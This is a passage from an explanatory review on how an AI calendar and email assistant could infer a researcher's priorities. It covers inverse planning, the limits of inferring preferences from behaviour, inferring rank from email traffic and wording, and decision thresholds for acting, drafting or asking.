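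An earlier project did have correct answers to check against, because the researchers had programmed the relationships. *PHASE* (Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues, 2021) presents 500 animations of pairs of simple figures. A figure could help the other reach its goal, hinder it or pursue a goal of its own. Inverse planning recognised these goals and relationships better than the neural networks the team tested. However, a planning program generated the figures' movements, which suits inverse planning because it assumes that the figures plan.

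Neither project tested rank. Chen and colleagues studied formality and intimacy in relationships and left differences in rank to future work. They suggest that rank may affect who starts an exchange and whether people take turns more than it affects what they exchange. Their model also treats the two people as a single planner with shared wishes, so it can't represent Maya agreeing to something reluctantly because her director suggested it. Intimacy doesn't determine her priorities either, since she may be quite formal with her student and still put the thesis before lunch with her closest friend.

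### Values and mistakes can look alike

Inverse planning assumes that people choose reasonably well, given what they want. Maya may keep the director's meetings because they matter more to her, or because she finds it hard to refuse a director and regrets it afterwards. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an observer who sees only behaviour can't separate what people value from how badly they plan (*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, 2017).

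A person can be modelled as a reward function, which assigns a value to every action in every situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour. The person's biases and mistakes are part of the planner. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because a planner can produce that behaviour whatever the reward function is. More observation can't rule out any reward function, since this result holds even if the assistant already knows what the person would do in every possible clash of priorities.

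When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could describe an explanation. By this measure, some absurd explanations of Maya's behaviour count as simple, because describing them takes little more space than describing the behaviour itself. She might value nothing and happen to behave as she does. She might value exactly what she does at every moment and never make a mistake. Or she might value the opposite and always choose the worst option.

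One believable explanation is that Maya cares about her student but gives way under pressure. This explanation has to specify how strong the pressure is and when she resists it, so Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to be longer, though they argue for this and don't prove it. They did prove that the values and the planning in any explanation can both be reversed with almost no increase in length. So favoring simpler explanations doesn't even let the assistant determine whether Maya wants her student to succeed.

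In a less absurd example of theirs, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has an excellent hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob is playing very confidently. She stays in the game. She may want his money and trust the odds that she will win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and trust his confidence that he will. An observer can't tell which goal she has without knowing what she believes about Bob's hand. An assistant that sees Maya walk into a budget review has the same difficulty if it doesn't know what she thinks will happen there.

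If Maya wants help acting better than she does now, it matters which of these explanations is correct. If she gives way to the director because she can't refuse, and the assistant mistakes this for a priority, it will give way on her behalf more reliably than she would. The distinction doesn't matter for an assistant that only predicts what she will do, because all these explanations predict the same behaviour.

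A similar problem arises when people learn from experience. Suppose Maya keeps whichever regular meetings she finds useful, but fails to notice half of the useful ones. If the student's meetings are useful 80% of the time, her choices will look like those of an accurate judge whose meetings are useful 40% of the time. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *From Observation to Intervention* that, for a standard model of learning, an observer who sees only the person's choices can do no better than guess which case is true, however long it watches.

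They also proved that an observer can expose confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes, by arranging a series of bad outcomes. A biased person keeps choosing the failing option after an unbiased person would have given up on it. The test wouldn't work on Maya, because she notices every useless meeting and would react as an accurate judge would. Even if it did, an assistant shouldn't sabotage her meetings to study her reactions. The assistant needs either reasonable assumptions about how people go wrong or some evidence besides her choices.

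### Assumptions about human error

Armstrong and Mindermann call their result "no reason for despair". People judge one another's wishes and failings all the time and often agree, although they face the same mathematical problem, so they must share assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake. They could not have learned these assumptions from observation alone. An assistant can use them too, but its conclusions will depend on them.

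Suppose the assistant assumes that Maya tends to give in to senior people, so that any meeting with the director gets one extra unit of utility that she wouldn't endorse on reflection. Under this assumption, she will keep the director's meeting 88% of the time if she really ranks the director higher, and half the time if she ranks the student higher. After the assistant sees her choose the director once and the student once, the probability that she ranks the director higher is 30%, compared with 50% if she has no such weakness. If the assistant assumes instead that guilt pulls her equally strongly towards the student, the probability is 70%. The assistant can't tell from these two choices which assumption is right.

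A careful assistant would allow for several kinds of error in a person's choices and estimate them together with the person's values. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes a method that jointly infers preferences, false beliefs and biases from someone's movements in a simple grid. A few actions often fit several explanations, and in those cases the method produced a range of explanations similar to the one people gave. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to language models playing a game with a partner. A model may contribute little because it gives little weight to its partner's benefit, plans only one step ahead or gives little weight to future benefits.

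Even a rough model of people's errors can be worth building. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), earlier research found that modelling people's systematic irrationality can reveal more about what they value than assuming they are perfectly rational.

Some errors also become rarer as a person learns. If Maya has only recently become head of her group, she may have attended early budget reviews because she didn't yet know that she could send the figures instead. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how to infer what people want while they are still learning to get it. It proves that some methods are guaranteed to work if the person's choices improve in certain ways, and that in other cases no method can offer such a guarantee. Maya's assistant therefore has reason to give less weight to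 choices from her first months in the job, even if her priorities haven't changed since.

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, studied yes-or-no decisions in which a person must balance two kinds of mistake. They found that greater uncertainty makes it easier to learn how the person weighs those mistakes, and that this can work even if the person doesn't decide optimally.

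Suppose Maya often has to choose between the student and a review before she knows whether the review will need her. She stays with the student when she thinks the chance that it will is 70%, but goes to the review when she thinks it is 80%. If she is weighing the two mistakes sensibly, leaving the student unnecessarily must be between 2.3 (0.7 ÷ 0.3) and 4 (0.8 ÷ 0.2) times as bad for her as missing a review that needed her. The earlier guess of −10 and −3 gives a ratio of about 3.3, which is within that range. If she had always known whether the review needed her, the assistant could not have inferred this ratio from her choices. To infer it, the assistant also needs to know how likely she thought it was that the review would need her, which a calendar rarely records.

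### Adding what people say

A few words from Maya to her assistant may also rule out explanations that fit all of her past choices. Suppose the assistant considers three reasons for keeping a budget review equally likely: the director's rank, her liking for the director, and her duty to sign off the figures. Maya then writes, "Find the student another time, I have to sign the figures." If she would write this 40% of the time when the figures were the reason and 5% of the time otherwise, the probability that they were the reason rises from 33% to 80%.

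Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant that combines words and actions in this way. It assumes that the person has a joint plan, carries out their own part and mentions some of the assistant's part aloud. For each possible goal, the assistant works out the plan and estimates how likely the person would be to act and speak as they did, using a language model to estimate the likelihood of the words. It then chooses the action that should bring the person to their goal with the least expected effort.

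In one test, a person in a maze wants one of four gems, which may be behind locked doors, and asks for "the red key" when there are three. The assistant can work out which key would be useful from where the person has been walking. Another test used simulated household tasks, such as laying a table. These are the average probabilities that the assistant gave to the person's true goal:

| Evidence used | Maze | Household |
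|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 31% | 25% |
| Words only | 55% | 37% |
| Both | 74% | 63% |

People who saw the same maze problems gave the true goal an average probability of 67%. Nobody could have reached 100%, because some problems had more than one possible goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deliberately included ambiguous instructions, so the benefit of combining words and actions may be smaller when people express themselves clearly.

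The assistant could also help without being sure of the person's goal. When the person asked it to unlock a red door and there were two, it chose the one that led to both of the gems the person was likely to want. Maya's assistant might similarly prepare the budget figures early, since she would need them whether she took them to the review or sent them and saw the student.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that an assistant can easily mistake its own actions for evidence of what the person wants. If it has done nothing, it might conclude that the person has chosen a goal that requires no help. Their assistant avoids this by learning only from what the person does. If Maya's assistant moves the student's meeting to Friday on its own, it should not treat the new entry as a sign that she ranks the director higher. The calendar would look the same if she had moved the meeting herself, so the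 assistant needs a record of who made each change.

The method has to check every possible goal, which is practical for four gems but not for everything Maya might want from a meeting. It also can't ask questions. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) addresses both limits with a kitchen robot. A language model lists what the person might be cooking and revises the list as they work, and the robot can ask a question if the answer seems worth the interruption. In cooking tasks, the robot made fewer mistakes than versions that used only words or only actions.

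The problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified also applies to language, because speaking is behaviour too and the listener has to assume something about why people speak. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues assume that people say things to help the assistant carry out their plan. This assumption is fair when Maya gives her assistant an instruction, but much weaker when she writes to the student, "I'm so sorry, I'd far rather be talking about your thesis." She may mean it, but she would probably write something similar even if she were looking forward to the review.

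## Working out who ranks above whom

The director's rank is one possible reason for Maya's choices, but the assistant can only consider it if it knows who outranks whom. For most people in her institute, it can look this up on the organisation chart. But the chart may be out of date, and it doesn't cover staff at a funder or a partner laboratory, so the assistant would have to infer their ranks from the mail. Researchers have been trying to infer rank from mail for more than twenty years, by counting messages and by reading them.

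### Who writes to whom

In *Email as Spectroscopy*, Tyler, Wilkinson and Huberman analysed the email that employees of HP Labs, a corporate research laboratory, sent one another between November 2002 and February 2003. They ignored the text and left out messages to more than ten people. They linked two employees who had exchanged at least 30 messages, with at least five from each. A program then drew the network as if the links were springs and the people repelled one another.

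The laboratory's leaders tended to be near the middle of the drawing. The 23 people nearest the centre were on average about two steps below the lab director, and the next 71 were about three and a half steps below. Further out, rank varied little with position. The next two rings averaged 3.9 and 4.0 steps below the director, while people at the outer edge averaged 3.7, ranking slightly higher than those two rings.

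Most later research uses mail from the mailboxes of 158 employees of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in December 2001. *A Comprehensive Gold Standard for the Enron Organizational Hierarchy* (Agarwal, Omuya and colleagues, 2012) used organisation charts found among the attachments to work out the positions of 1,518 people. This gave 13,724 pairs in which one person was above the other in the chain of command. For each pair, a program picked as the superior the person who had exchanged mail with more people (this count is called degree centrality). It was right 83.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

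Some of that success came from how investigators chose the mailboxes. They wanted evidence about the company's affairs, so they mostly took mail from senior people, and the collection therefore contains far more of their mail than anyone else's. The program was right 94% of the time when only one member of a pair was in the selected group, but 75% of the time when neither was.

An assistant that reads only Maya's mail has an extreme version of this problem. It can see everyone she writes to, but it sees other people's correspondence only when they include her. Ranking people by degree centrality would therefore put Maya above everyone else in her mailbox, including her director.

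Josephs, Peng and Crawford (2022), in *Communication network dynamics in a large organizational hierarchy*, checked some of these ideas at Microsoft, a successful company, using the reporting lines of about 200,000 employees and counts of the emails they exchanged in May 2019. Senior employees did have more correspondents on average. They also heard back from people they wrote to more often than they replied to people who wrote to them.

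Response time might be a better clue, since people may answer their boss first. Rowe and colleagues used it in 2007 as one of several measures for ranking Enron employees, but Agarwal and colleagues point out that Rowe's team didn't measure how well the ranking worked. The Microsoft data consisted of monthly totals, which don't show how quickly anyone replied.

Josephs and colleagues also tried to reconstruct each team's organisation chart from its mail. They tested one published method that assumes people write to each other less the further apart they are in the hierarchy, and another that assumes people are reluctant to write to those below them. Neither consistently beat a crude baseline, and both did worse overall than a method that connects everyone through the busiest links, possibly in part because people at the top and bottom wrote to each other more than the theories predict. Mail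 traffic was a much better guide to who worked together. That month, 9.1% of pairs within a team exchanged mail, compared with 0.2% of pairs in different teams.

### Requests, hedges and commitment

Gilbert (2012), in *Phrases that signal workplace hierarchy*, looked for wording that distinguishes mail sent up the hierarchy. A message counted as upward only if every recipient outranked the sender, and as not upward only if no recipient did. Among the strongest predictors listed by the trade publication CIO, "thought you would", "are available" and "kitchen" suggested upward mail, while "have you been" and "you gave" suggested the opposite. "Thought you would" sounds like someone being careful with a boss, but "kitchen" is harder to explain. The labels covered only 132 people, so a few employees who wrote about a kitchen could have affected the results.

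Prabhakaran and Rambow (2014) set a task closer to the assistant's. Given a single email thread and two people who had exchanged a message in it, their program had to predict which one was the superior. They found that superiors made more requests and subordinates wrote at greater length.

In a follow-up, *Author Commitment and Social Power*, Prabhakaran, Ganeshkumar and Rambow (2018) studied how firmly writers commit to their claims. They distinguished committed statements ("John will submit the report") from uncommitted ones ("John may submit the report") and from claims attributed to someone else ("Sara says John will submit the report"). After adjusting for message length, subordinates made 48% more uncommitted statements than superiors and attributed claims to others 65% more often. Committed statements were about equally common in both groups. The word "need" can suggest either rank,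 since "I need the report" suggests a superior and "do you need the report?" suggests a subordinate.

Differences this large between groups can still be of little help in judging one pair of people. Suppose that in a month's mail to Maya, a superior would make four uncommitted statements on average and a subordinate about six. If the assistant counts six and such statements occur at random, the odds that the writer is the subordinate are only about 1.5 to 1. Prabhakaran and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when labelling words by commitment raised their program's accuracy only from 70.2% to 70.8%.

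A neural network did better. Lam, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Power Networks*, had one process each email separately and then combine the results. They hid greetings and signatures so that it couldn't simply learn the roles of particular employees. All the programs in this table worked on Enron mail, and guessing would have been right half the time:

| Evidence | Pairs tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
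| Number of correspondents | Anyone in the same chain of command | 83.9% |
| Number of correspondents | People who wrote to each other | 87.6% |
| Gilbert's phrases | People who wrote to each other | 82.4% |
| Wording and thread structure (2014) | Two people in one thread | 73.0% |
| Neural network (2018) | Two people in one thread | 80.4% |
| Neural network (2018) | All mail between two people | 83.0% |

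Agarwal and colleagues got the result for Gilbert's phrases by using them in their own program. The tests used different sets of people, so small differences between the results mean little, but reading the mail had no clear advantage over counting correspondents.

Each program was also given only pairs in which one person outranked the other. Among 1,518 employees, about 1.15 million pairs are possible, and only 1.2% of them were in the same chain of command. Maya's student and the visiting researcher aren't in the same chain of command either, but a program of this kind would still name one of them as the superior because it can't answer "neither".

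It's hard to know how far the Enron results apply elsewhere. Josephs and colleagues call the company uniquely dysfunctional and warn that its mail may not represent healthier firms. Contact patterns also changed as the crisis approached. According to Discover, about a month before the collapse, the number of groups in which every member had direct email contact with every other rose from 100 to almost 800.

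The Microsoft study supports the finding that senior people have more correspondents, but its data included no message text, so it couldn't test the findings about wording. Prabhakaran and colleagues say the wording findings may reflect one company's culture at one time, and they call for studies of other organisations. Much has also changed since 2001, and if an AI system drafted the student's message, the hedges may reflect the system more than the student.

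### What current language models make of power

Language models can draw on much more context than a list of phrases, but they still have difficulty judging power. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Shape of Power*, tested six models on 100 scenes from French and Egyptian films about everyday life. Two native speakers labelled each scene, including the characters' relationship and any difference in power. On the scale used for these labels, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

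Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people about the general type of relationship almost as well as they agreed with each other. It scored 0.82 in French and 0.92 in Arabic, compared with 0.85 and 0.97 for people. People agreed less about differences in power, scoring only 0.57 in French and 0.44 in Arabic. The models scored 0.12 to 0.35 in French and 0.08 to 0.23 in Arabic.

Disagreement between people limits how well any model can do here, though newer models may do better and film dialogue differs from office email. In one film about an abusive father, one labeller saw a parent's authority and the other saw coercion. If two people who have watched the same scene can't agree on who has power, an assistant shouldn't be very confident about the rank of a colleague it knows only from a few emails.

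### When rank and priority part

Suppose the assistant had to choose which meeting to keep whenever a senior person's clashed with a junior person's, and Maya would keep the senior person's 70% of the time. If the assistant identified the senior person correctly 83% of the time, and always kept the meeting of whoever it thought was senior, it would match Maya's choice in 63% of clashes (0.83 × 0.7 + 0.17 × 0.3). With a perfect organisation chart, it would match her in 70%, and no further information about rank could raise that figure.

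Maya's student, for example, ranks below nearly everyone in the building but has the most urgent deadline. The director's secretary may also rank below Maya, but controls the director's diary. If the secretary asks Maya to confirm a time by noon and the assistant leaves the message until evening, Maya may lose the meeting where she has to sign off the figures. The secretary also writes to many people and makes requests all day, so a program trained on Enron mail might well misclassify the secretary as a senior manager. It would then give the message a sensible priority for the wrong reason, and might also put the secretary's lunch invitation ahead of the thesis.

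Relatives and clients don't appear on the chart. Tyler and colleagues excluded mail to and from outsiders, and Agarwal and colleagues took their ranks from internal charts, so neither study covers the school or a funder. A junior officer at a funding agency may have no authority within the agency but still strongly influence whether Maya can pay her group next year. Maya would probably write to this officer as carefully as a subordinate writes to a boss.

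Prabhakaran, Rambow and Diab, in *Who's (Really) the Boss?*, distinguish such situational power, which a person appears to have in a particular exchange, from organisational hierarchy. Situational power may be more useful than rank for inferring priorities, but it can change from one thread to the next. Once the grant is settled, for example, the officer may have no particular claim on Maya's time.

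Psychologists have long distinguished several sources of power, and the list that Atif and colleagues used includes official position, rewards, threats, expertise, personal admiration and control of information. By this account, the secretary has power through information and the funding officer through rewards. *ZenGen* (2026), which sets out the social skills a language model needs, has models look for differences in position, expertise, age and reputation.

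Programs tend to confuse these sources. Lam and colleagues' network classified "Don't use the ftp site while I am away" as an order from a superior, but the sender was a subordinate who probably knew more about file transfers. It also classified a superior's polite request as coming from a subordinate. The language models in the film test often labelled power based on threats or rewards as legitimate authority. An assistant that makes this error could mistake a colleague who bullies Maya for someone she has a duty to obey.

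### What the chart leaves out

An organisation chart can be a poor guide to who directs the work. At HP Labs, Tyler and colleagues used email to divide employees into 66 groups, 17 of which contained people from more than one unit. They interviewed 16 people from seven of the groups, and all 16 said their group reflected reality. Some departmental groups included interns missing from the chart or people whose entries were out of date.

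All seven groups had a leader, but in the informal groups the leader was a coordinator rather than a department head. One group, which was developing a circuit board for a printer, included a researcher, an engineer and a project manager from three different laboratories, and the project manager led it. In another, someone from the lab director's office led five people from the finance department who were working on a merger. An assistant that relied on the chart would not have known that these leaders could set deadlines for the others.

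### Deference in different cultures

People from different places also show respect differently. Suppose the visiting researcher runs a laboratory twice the size of Maya's and comes from a country where formal, deferential letters are normal between equals. She writes that she would be most grateful if Maya might consider a short meeting. A program trained on Enron mail could easily conclude that she ranks below Maya. It could make the opposite mistake about a new postdoc from a place where colleagues are blunt with everyone.

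Atif and colleagues point out that most computational studies of power use English from Western settings. Labellers sometimes disagreed over whether a character's influence came from expertise or personal charisma in their Egyptian scenes, but never in the French ones. The researchers draw no conclusions about the two cultures, because their data cover only two languages. They did find that models often misread expressions such as "Inshallah", which many Egyptians use in ordinary conversation, as evidence of a character's religion. The human labellers often left the religion blank for lack of evidence.

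Similar problems may arise within a single office. As Prabhakaran and colleagues recount, the linguist Robin Lakoff argued in 1973 that women hedge more than men, and many later studies supported this. Others found that hedging depended on social position. If women at Maya's institute hedge more, an assistant that treats hedges as a sign of low rank will systematically place them too low.

### What models do when the evidence runs out

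Sometimes the assistant has to put one of two people first when the mail, the chart and Maya's past choices provide no useful evidence about them. A language model will usually choose anyway, and AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) studied whom such choices tend to favor in *Need or Reputation?*. They asked five models to play a professor who receives email requests for a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or the professor's CV.

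In a pilot, each model received one request at a time and approved every one. The researchers then changed the task so that the professor could help only one person. In one experiment, the model chose between an undergraduate, a PhD candidate, a postdoctoral researcher and a tenured professor, all from the same country. In another, it chose between two people of the same seniority, one from the Global North and one from the Global South. These labels roughly separate richer regions from poorer ones, although the Global South in this study included Qatar and Singapore.

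| Model | Most frequent choice for an article | Most frequent choice for the CV | Chose the Global South |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | PhD candidate (100%) | PhD candidate (99.8%) | 74.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PhD candidate (93.4%) | PhD candidate (95.0%) | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | PhD candidate (78.2%) | Tenured professor (72.7%) | 80.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PhD candidate (98.8%) | PhD candidate (39.8%) | 30.2% |
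| Gemma 3n E2B | Tenured professor (59.1%) | Postdoctoral researcher (78.4%) | 14.9% |

The three large models strongly favoured people from poor countries, and seem to have used a person's country mainly as a sign of need. The researchers estimate that if the two countries had equal incomes, Claude would choose the person from the Global South 48% of the time, Gemini 60% and GPT-4o 35%. The two small models, Llama and Gemma, would do so only 11% to 13% of the time. Claude refused to choose in 3.3% of cases, usually on the grounds that choosing by nationality is discriminatory, but it chose by nationality in nearly all the others.

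Some of the apparent preferences depended on the order of the options. For articles, Llama chose the person from the Global South 71% to 87% of the time when that person was listed first, but only 7% to 14% when listed second. In one of the orders in the seniority test, Gemma picked the second option every time. Across all the models, an undergraduate was chosen 355 times, and in 353 of those cases the undergraduate was listed first. GPT-4o and Gemini, however, favoured the PhD candidate in every order.

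The models' explanations described PhD candidates as being at a critical and vulnerable stage, or professors as credible and accountable. The models wrote these explanations after answering, so they may not describe how the models chose. The prompts also mentioned the PhD candidate's dissertation but gave no purpose for the postdoctoral researcher or the professor. The models cited the dissertation in 89% of their explanations for choosing the PhD candidate, so part of the preference may have been for the person with a stated purpose.

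A forced choice also can't show how strong a preference is. Because the researchers used a setting that makes a model give its most probable answer, a model that leans 51 to 49 towards the PhD candidate gives the same answer as one that leans 99 to 1. The experiment doesn't show whether the models would still consider seniority or nationality if they knew what each person needed the material for. AlDahoul and colleagues acknowledge that preferring the needier person may be a reasonable way to break a tie.

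Still, the pilot suggests that an assistant can look impartial as long as it can grant every request. Maya might try one for a quiet month, see it treat everyone politely, and not learn whose requests it would turn down in a busy month. When two people later want the same hour, the assistant may use the model's own default to choose between them.

That default can also distort what the assistant learns from Maya later. Suppose it starts with a 95% probability that a doctoral student ranks above a director, then sees Maya keep the director's meeting three times out of four. If it had started from even odds, those choices would raise the probability that the director ranks higher to 88%. With this default, the probability would reach only 28%. (The 95% is an assumption, because a model that picks PhD candidates 95% of the time doesn't necessarily assign a 95% probability to their ranking higher.)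 The earlier starting assumption came from other research heads, who at least have jobs like Maya's. This one comes from the model's training, so replacing the model could change who gets her time even if her priorities stay the same.

The small models matter because they can run on a phone or laptop, which makes them well suited to a private mail assistant. If such an assistant lists the newest message first, the last person to write may gain an advantage that Maya never intended. A quick check is to give the model the same two requests in both orders. If its answer changes, the assistant should treat who comes first as undecided.

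## When to act, ask or wait

Even if the assistant can't tell whether the director or the student should come first, it has to decide what to do about Thursday. It can choose one of them, ask Maya, or leave both meetings in the calendar for now. How sure it should be before choosing depends on how much trouble a mistake would cause her and how much she minds being asked.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes how LookOut, a Microsoft research system that worked with the Outlook mail and calendar program, calculated whether to act, ask or wait. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the message would make them want to schedule a meeting or check their calendar. Based on that estimate, it did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. LookOut was first trained on about 1,000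 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling, and it kept learning from what each user did after opening a message.

### Where the thresholds come from

Suppose the probability that the user wants to schedule something is *p*. The expected utility of each option is

p × (its utility if the user wants this) + (1 − p) × (its utility if the user doesn't)

Horvitz measured utility on a scale from 0 to 1. These values are only an illustration:

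| Option | User wants to schedule | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in an appointment | 1.0 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Doing nothing is best when *p* is below 37.5%, the point where 0.8p + 0.7(1 − p) equals 0.3p + (1 − p). Asking is best between 37.5% and about 78%, and filling in the appointment is best above that. If LookOut couldn't ask, it would start acting at 59%, so the option to ask spares the user some unwanted appointments and some missed ones.

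The thresholds should change with the circumstances. An unwanted calendar window does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so LookOut should need more confidence before it acts. When the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the threshold should be lower. LookOut could also do less when its confidence was low. If it couldn't identify the day a message referred to, it showed the most relevant week and let the user choose.

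### Maya's Thursday

LookOut's users often wanted nothing at all. On Maya's Thursday, one of the two meetings has to give way, so there is a right move to make whatever her priorities are. Suppose a right move is worth 1 to her, a wrong one costs 4, a question costs 0.3 and doing nothing is worth 0. (The earlier calculation gave the two possible mistakes different costs, but one figure is enough here.) If *p* is the probability that the assistant's best guess is right, acting yields

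p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4

If Maya always answers correctly, asking yields 1 − 0.3, or 0.7, however unsure the assistant is. The assistant should therefore act without asking only when 5*p* − 4 is more than 0.7, or when *p* is above 0.94. Asking is also better than doing nothing, as long as she is there to answer.

The assistant could instead prepare the change as a draft that Maya can undo before anyone else hears about it. If a mistake then loses only 0.5, the draft's expected value is 1.5p − 0.5 and the threshold drops to 0.80. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) lists such help, which the user can reject, as a separate option from silence, questions and action.

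The four past clashes put the probability that Maya ranks the director above the student at 0.88. When the assistant found that the student had asked to move two of those meetings, it fell to 0.5:

| Probability of being right | Final move | Draft | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 0.50 | −1.50 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

At a probability of 0.88, the assistant should draft the change but not carry it out unasked. At 0.5, it should ask before doing either. But the 0.88 is a probability about her ranking. If the right move is whatever she would choose on Thursday, the probability is only 0.68, as calculated earlier. A draft would then yield 0.52, so the assistant should again ask first.

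Maya would struggle to say how many units of utility a wrongly moved meeting costs her. But the threshold depends only on a ratio:

threshold = 1 − cost of a question ÷ (value of a right move + cost of a wrong one)

With these numbers, replacing a wrong move with a right one gains 5, which is worth asking about 17 questions. With a draft, the gain is worth asking five. Maya could probably tell whether 17 questions sounds like too many.

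LookOut came with default utilities, but users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz points out that a threshold set by hand still implies a set of utilities. The assistant's maker or Maya's institute could also choose the starting values, though neither would know which weeks leave her the least room for error. The assistant needs her permission for some moves, however high *p* is.

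Asking is worth less if Maya answers carelessly. If she gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, the expected value of asking is 0.95 − 0.05 × 4 − 0.3 = 0.45, and the assistant should act without asking when its probability of being right is above 0.89.

### Sharing a goal that only one side knows

An assistance game is a more general model of this kind of help. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines it as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what produces it. Because they share the reward, the robot has a reason to find out what the human wants, and the human has a reason to teach the robot.

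Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that the usual way of training chatbots does little to encourage questions. It rewards single responses that people rate highly, so a model gains more from a confident answer than from admitting that it doesn't know what the user meant. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the person really wants, so a misleading answer gains nothing from a good rating.

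To show that such games can work on a larger scale, Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistant for the video game Minecraft. It helps someone build a house without knowing which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs they want. With a simulated builder, it cut the blocks the builder had to place or break from 200 to 158, and the pair completed more of the house. Real players also needed fewer actions with its help, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human.

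This assistant learned from what the player did. In one case, it built the walls too high. After the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the rest. It could also dig the foundations while knowing very little about the design.

An assistance game needs a model of how the person behaves, and a wrong model can produce a poor assistant. If Maya's assistant expects her to correct every mistake, it will act too freely in a week when she has no time to check. Her priorities may also change from one clash to the next. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a repeated game in which the person's preferences can change between rounds.

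### What an answer is worth

The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, calculate it for a question as

value = expected utility of the best action after the answer − expected utility of the best action now

The assistant should ask if the expected gain from an answer is greater than the burden of asking. When Maya's assistant is 88% sure, a final move is worth 0.4 and a correct answer would raise that to 1, a gain of 0.6. When it is 50% sure, its best option without an answer is to do nothing, which is worth 0, so the gain is 1.

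A question can reduce the assistant's uncertainty without helping it decide what to do. Suppose the assistant is certain that Maya would keep Thursday's review, but thinks she is equally likely to do so out of duty or because she likes the director. Asking which it is would remove one bit of uncertainty but wouldn't help with Thursday, because she would attend the review either way. If the assistant were instead 88% sure which meeting she would keep, asking her would remove only about half a bit but could prevent a serious mistake.

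Knowing her reason for attending could still help later, for instance when the director suggests coffee. A calculation that covers only the next decision leaves out this benefit.

Dong and colleagues argue that an assistant should need more confidence to act without asking when the stakes are higher. If Maya's assistant is 88% sure where she wants to have lunch, it should book a table, but it shouldn't cancel a thesis meeting with the same confidence. Many systems instead ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed level. The researchers tested their method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, with a correct diagnosis worth ten times as much as a correctly guessed animal. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty for asking.

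### REVOIR

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, which uses a language model to make this calculation. In the version that answers questions, the model proposes five guesses at what the user means, scores how well each fits the conversation, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. It then writes five possible questions. For each question, it simulates the user's answer under each guess, updates the weights and estimates how good its final response would be. REVOIR asks the best question if the expected improvement over responding at once outweighs the effort for the user. Users can set how much that effort counts by saying how many words they are willing to read and write.

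When the user can correct a response, REVOIR adds the expected benefit of a correction to the value of responding immediately. The assistant may learn as much from having a wrong first attempt corrected as it would have from asking a question.

In one test, an assistant prepared meals in a simulated kitchen for people with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or having drinks served first. Given examples of users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% of preferences for new users and 59% for users who were in the examples. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Without examples, REVOIR satisfied about half, roughly the same as a method that always asked, but it asked one-eleventh as many questions.

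In this test, the penalty for each question REVOIR asked was only 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference was worth 1. It probably asked so few because it predicted that most further answers would not change the meal. REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, whereas its competitors could ask while cooking.

The other test used ambiguous factual questions, and the researchers varied whether the user could correct an answer. With one small model and fairly generous word limits, REVOIR asked 5.2 questions on average when its answer was final. When the user could correct the answer, it asked 2.4 questions and received 1.2 corrections. With the tightest limits, questions also fell, from 1.9 to 1.0, but corrections brought the total to 2.2. Maya might not find that an improvement, since she would have to read a wrong answer before she could correct it.

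More reasoning didn't reliably lead models to ask when they should. Without REVOIR, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when its reasoning effort was set above low. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues think it spent the extra effort improving its answer rather than considering whether it had understood the question. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often answered several interpretations at once instead of asking or choosing one, and its long answers scored better than those of the methods that asked. This can work for a factual question, but not when Maya's assistant has to choose which of two meetings she attends.

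The users in both tests were language models. To check the simulation, nine people read some of the conversations about factual questions and judged whether the final answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases. But they would have accepted ten of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected, so real users might offer fewer corrections than REVOIR received here. REVOIR still performed well when the simulated user sometimes replied with remarks such as "Just go with your best guess."

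### Training and testing models to ask

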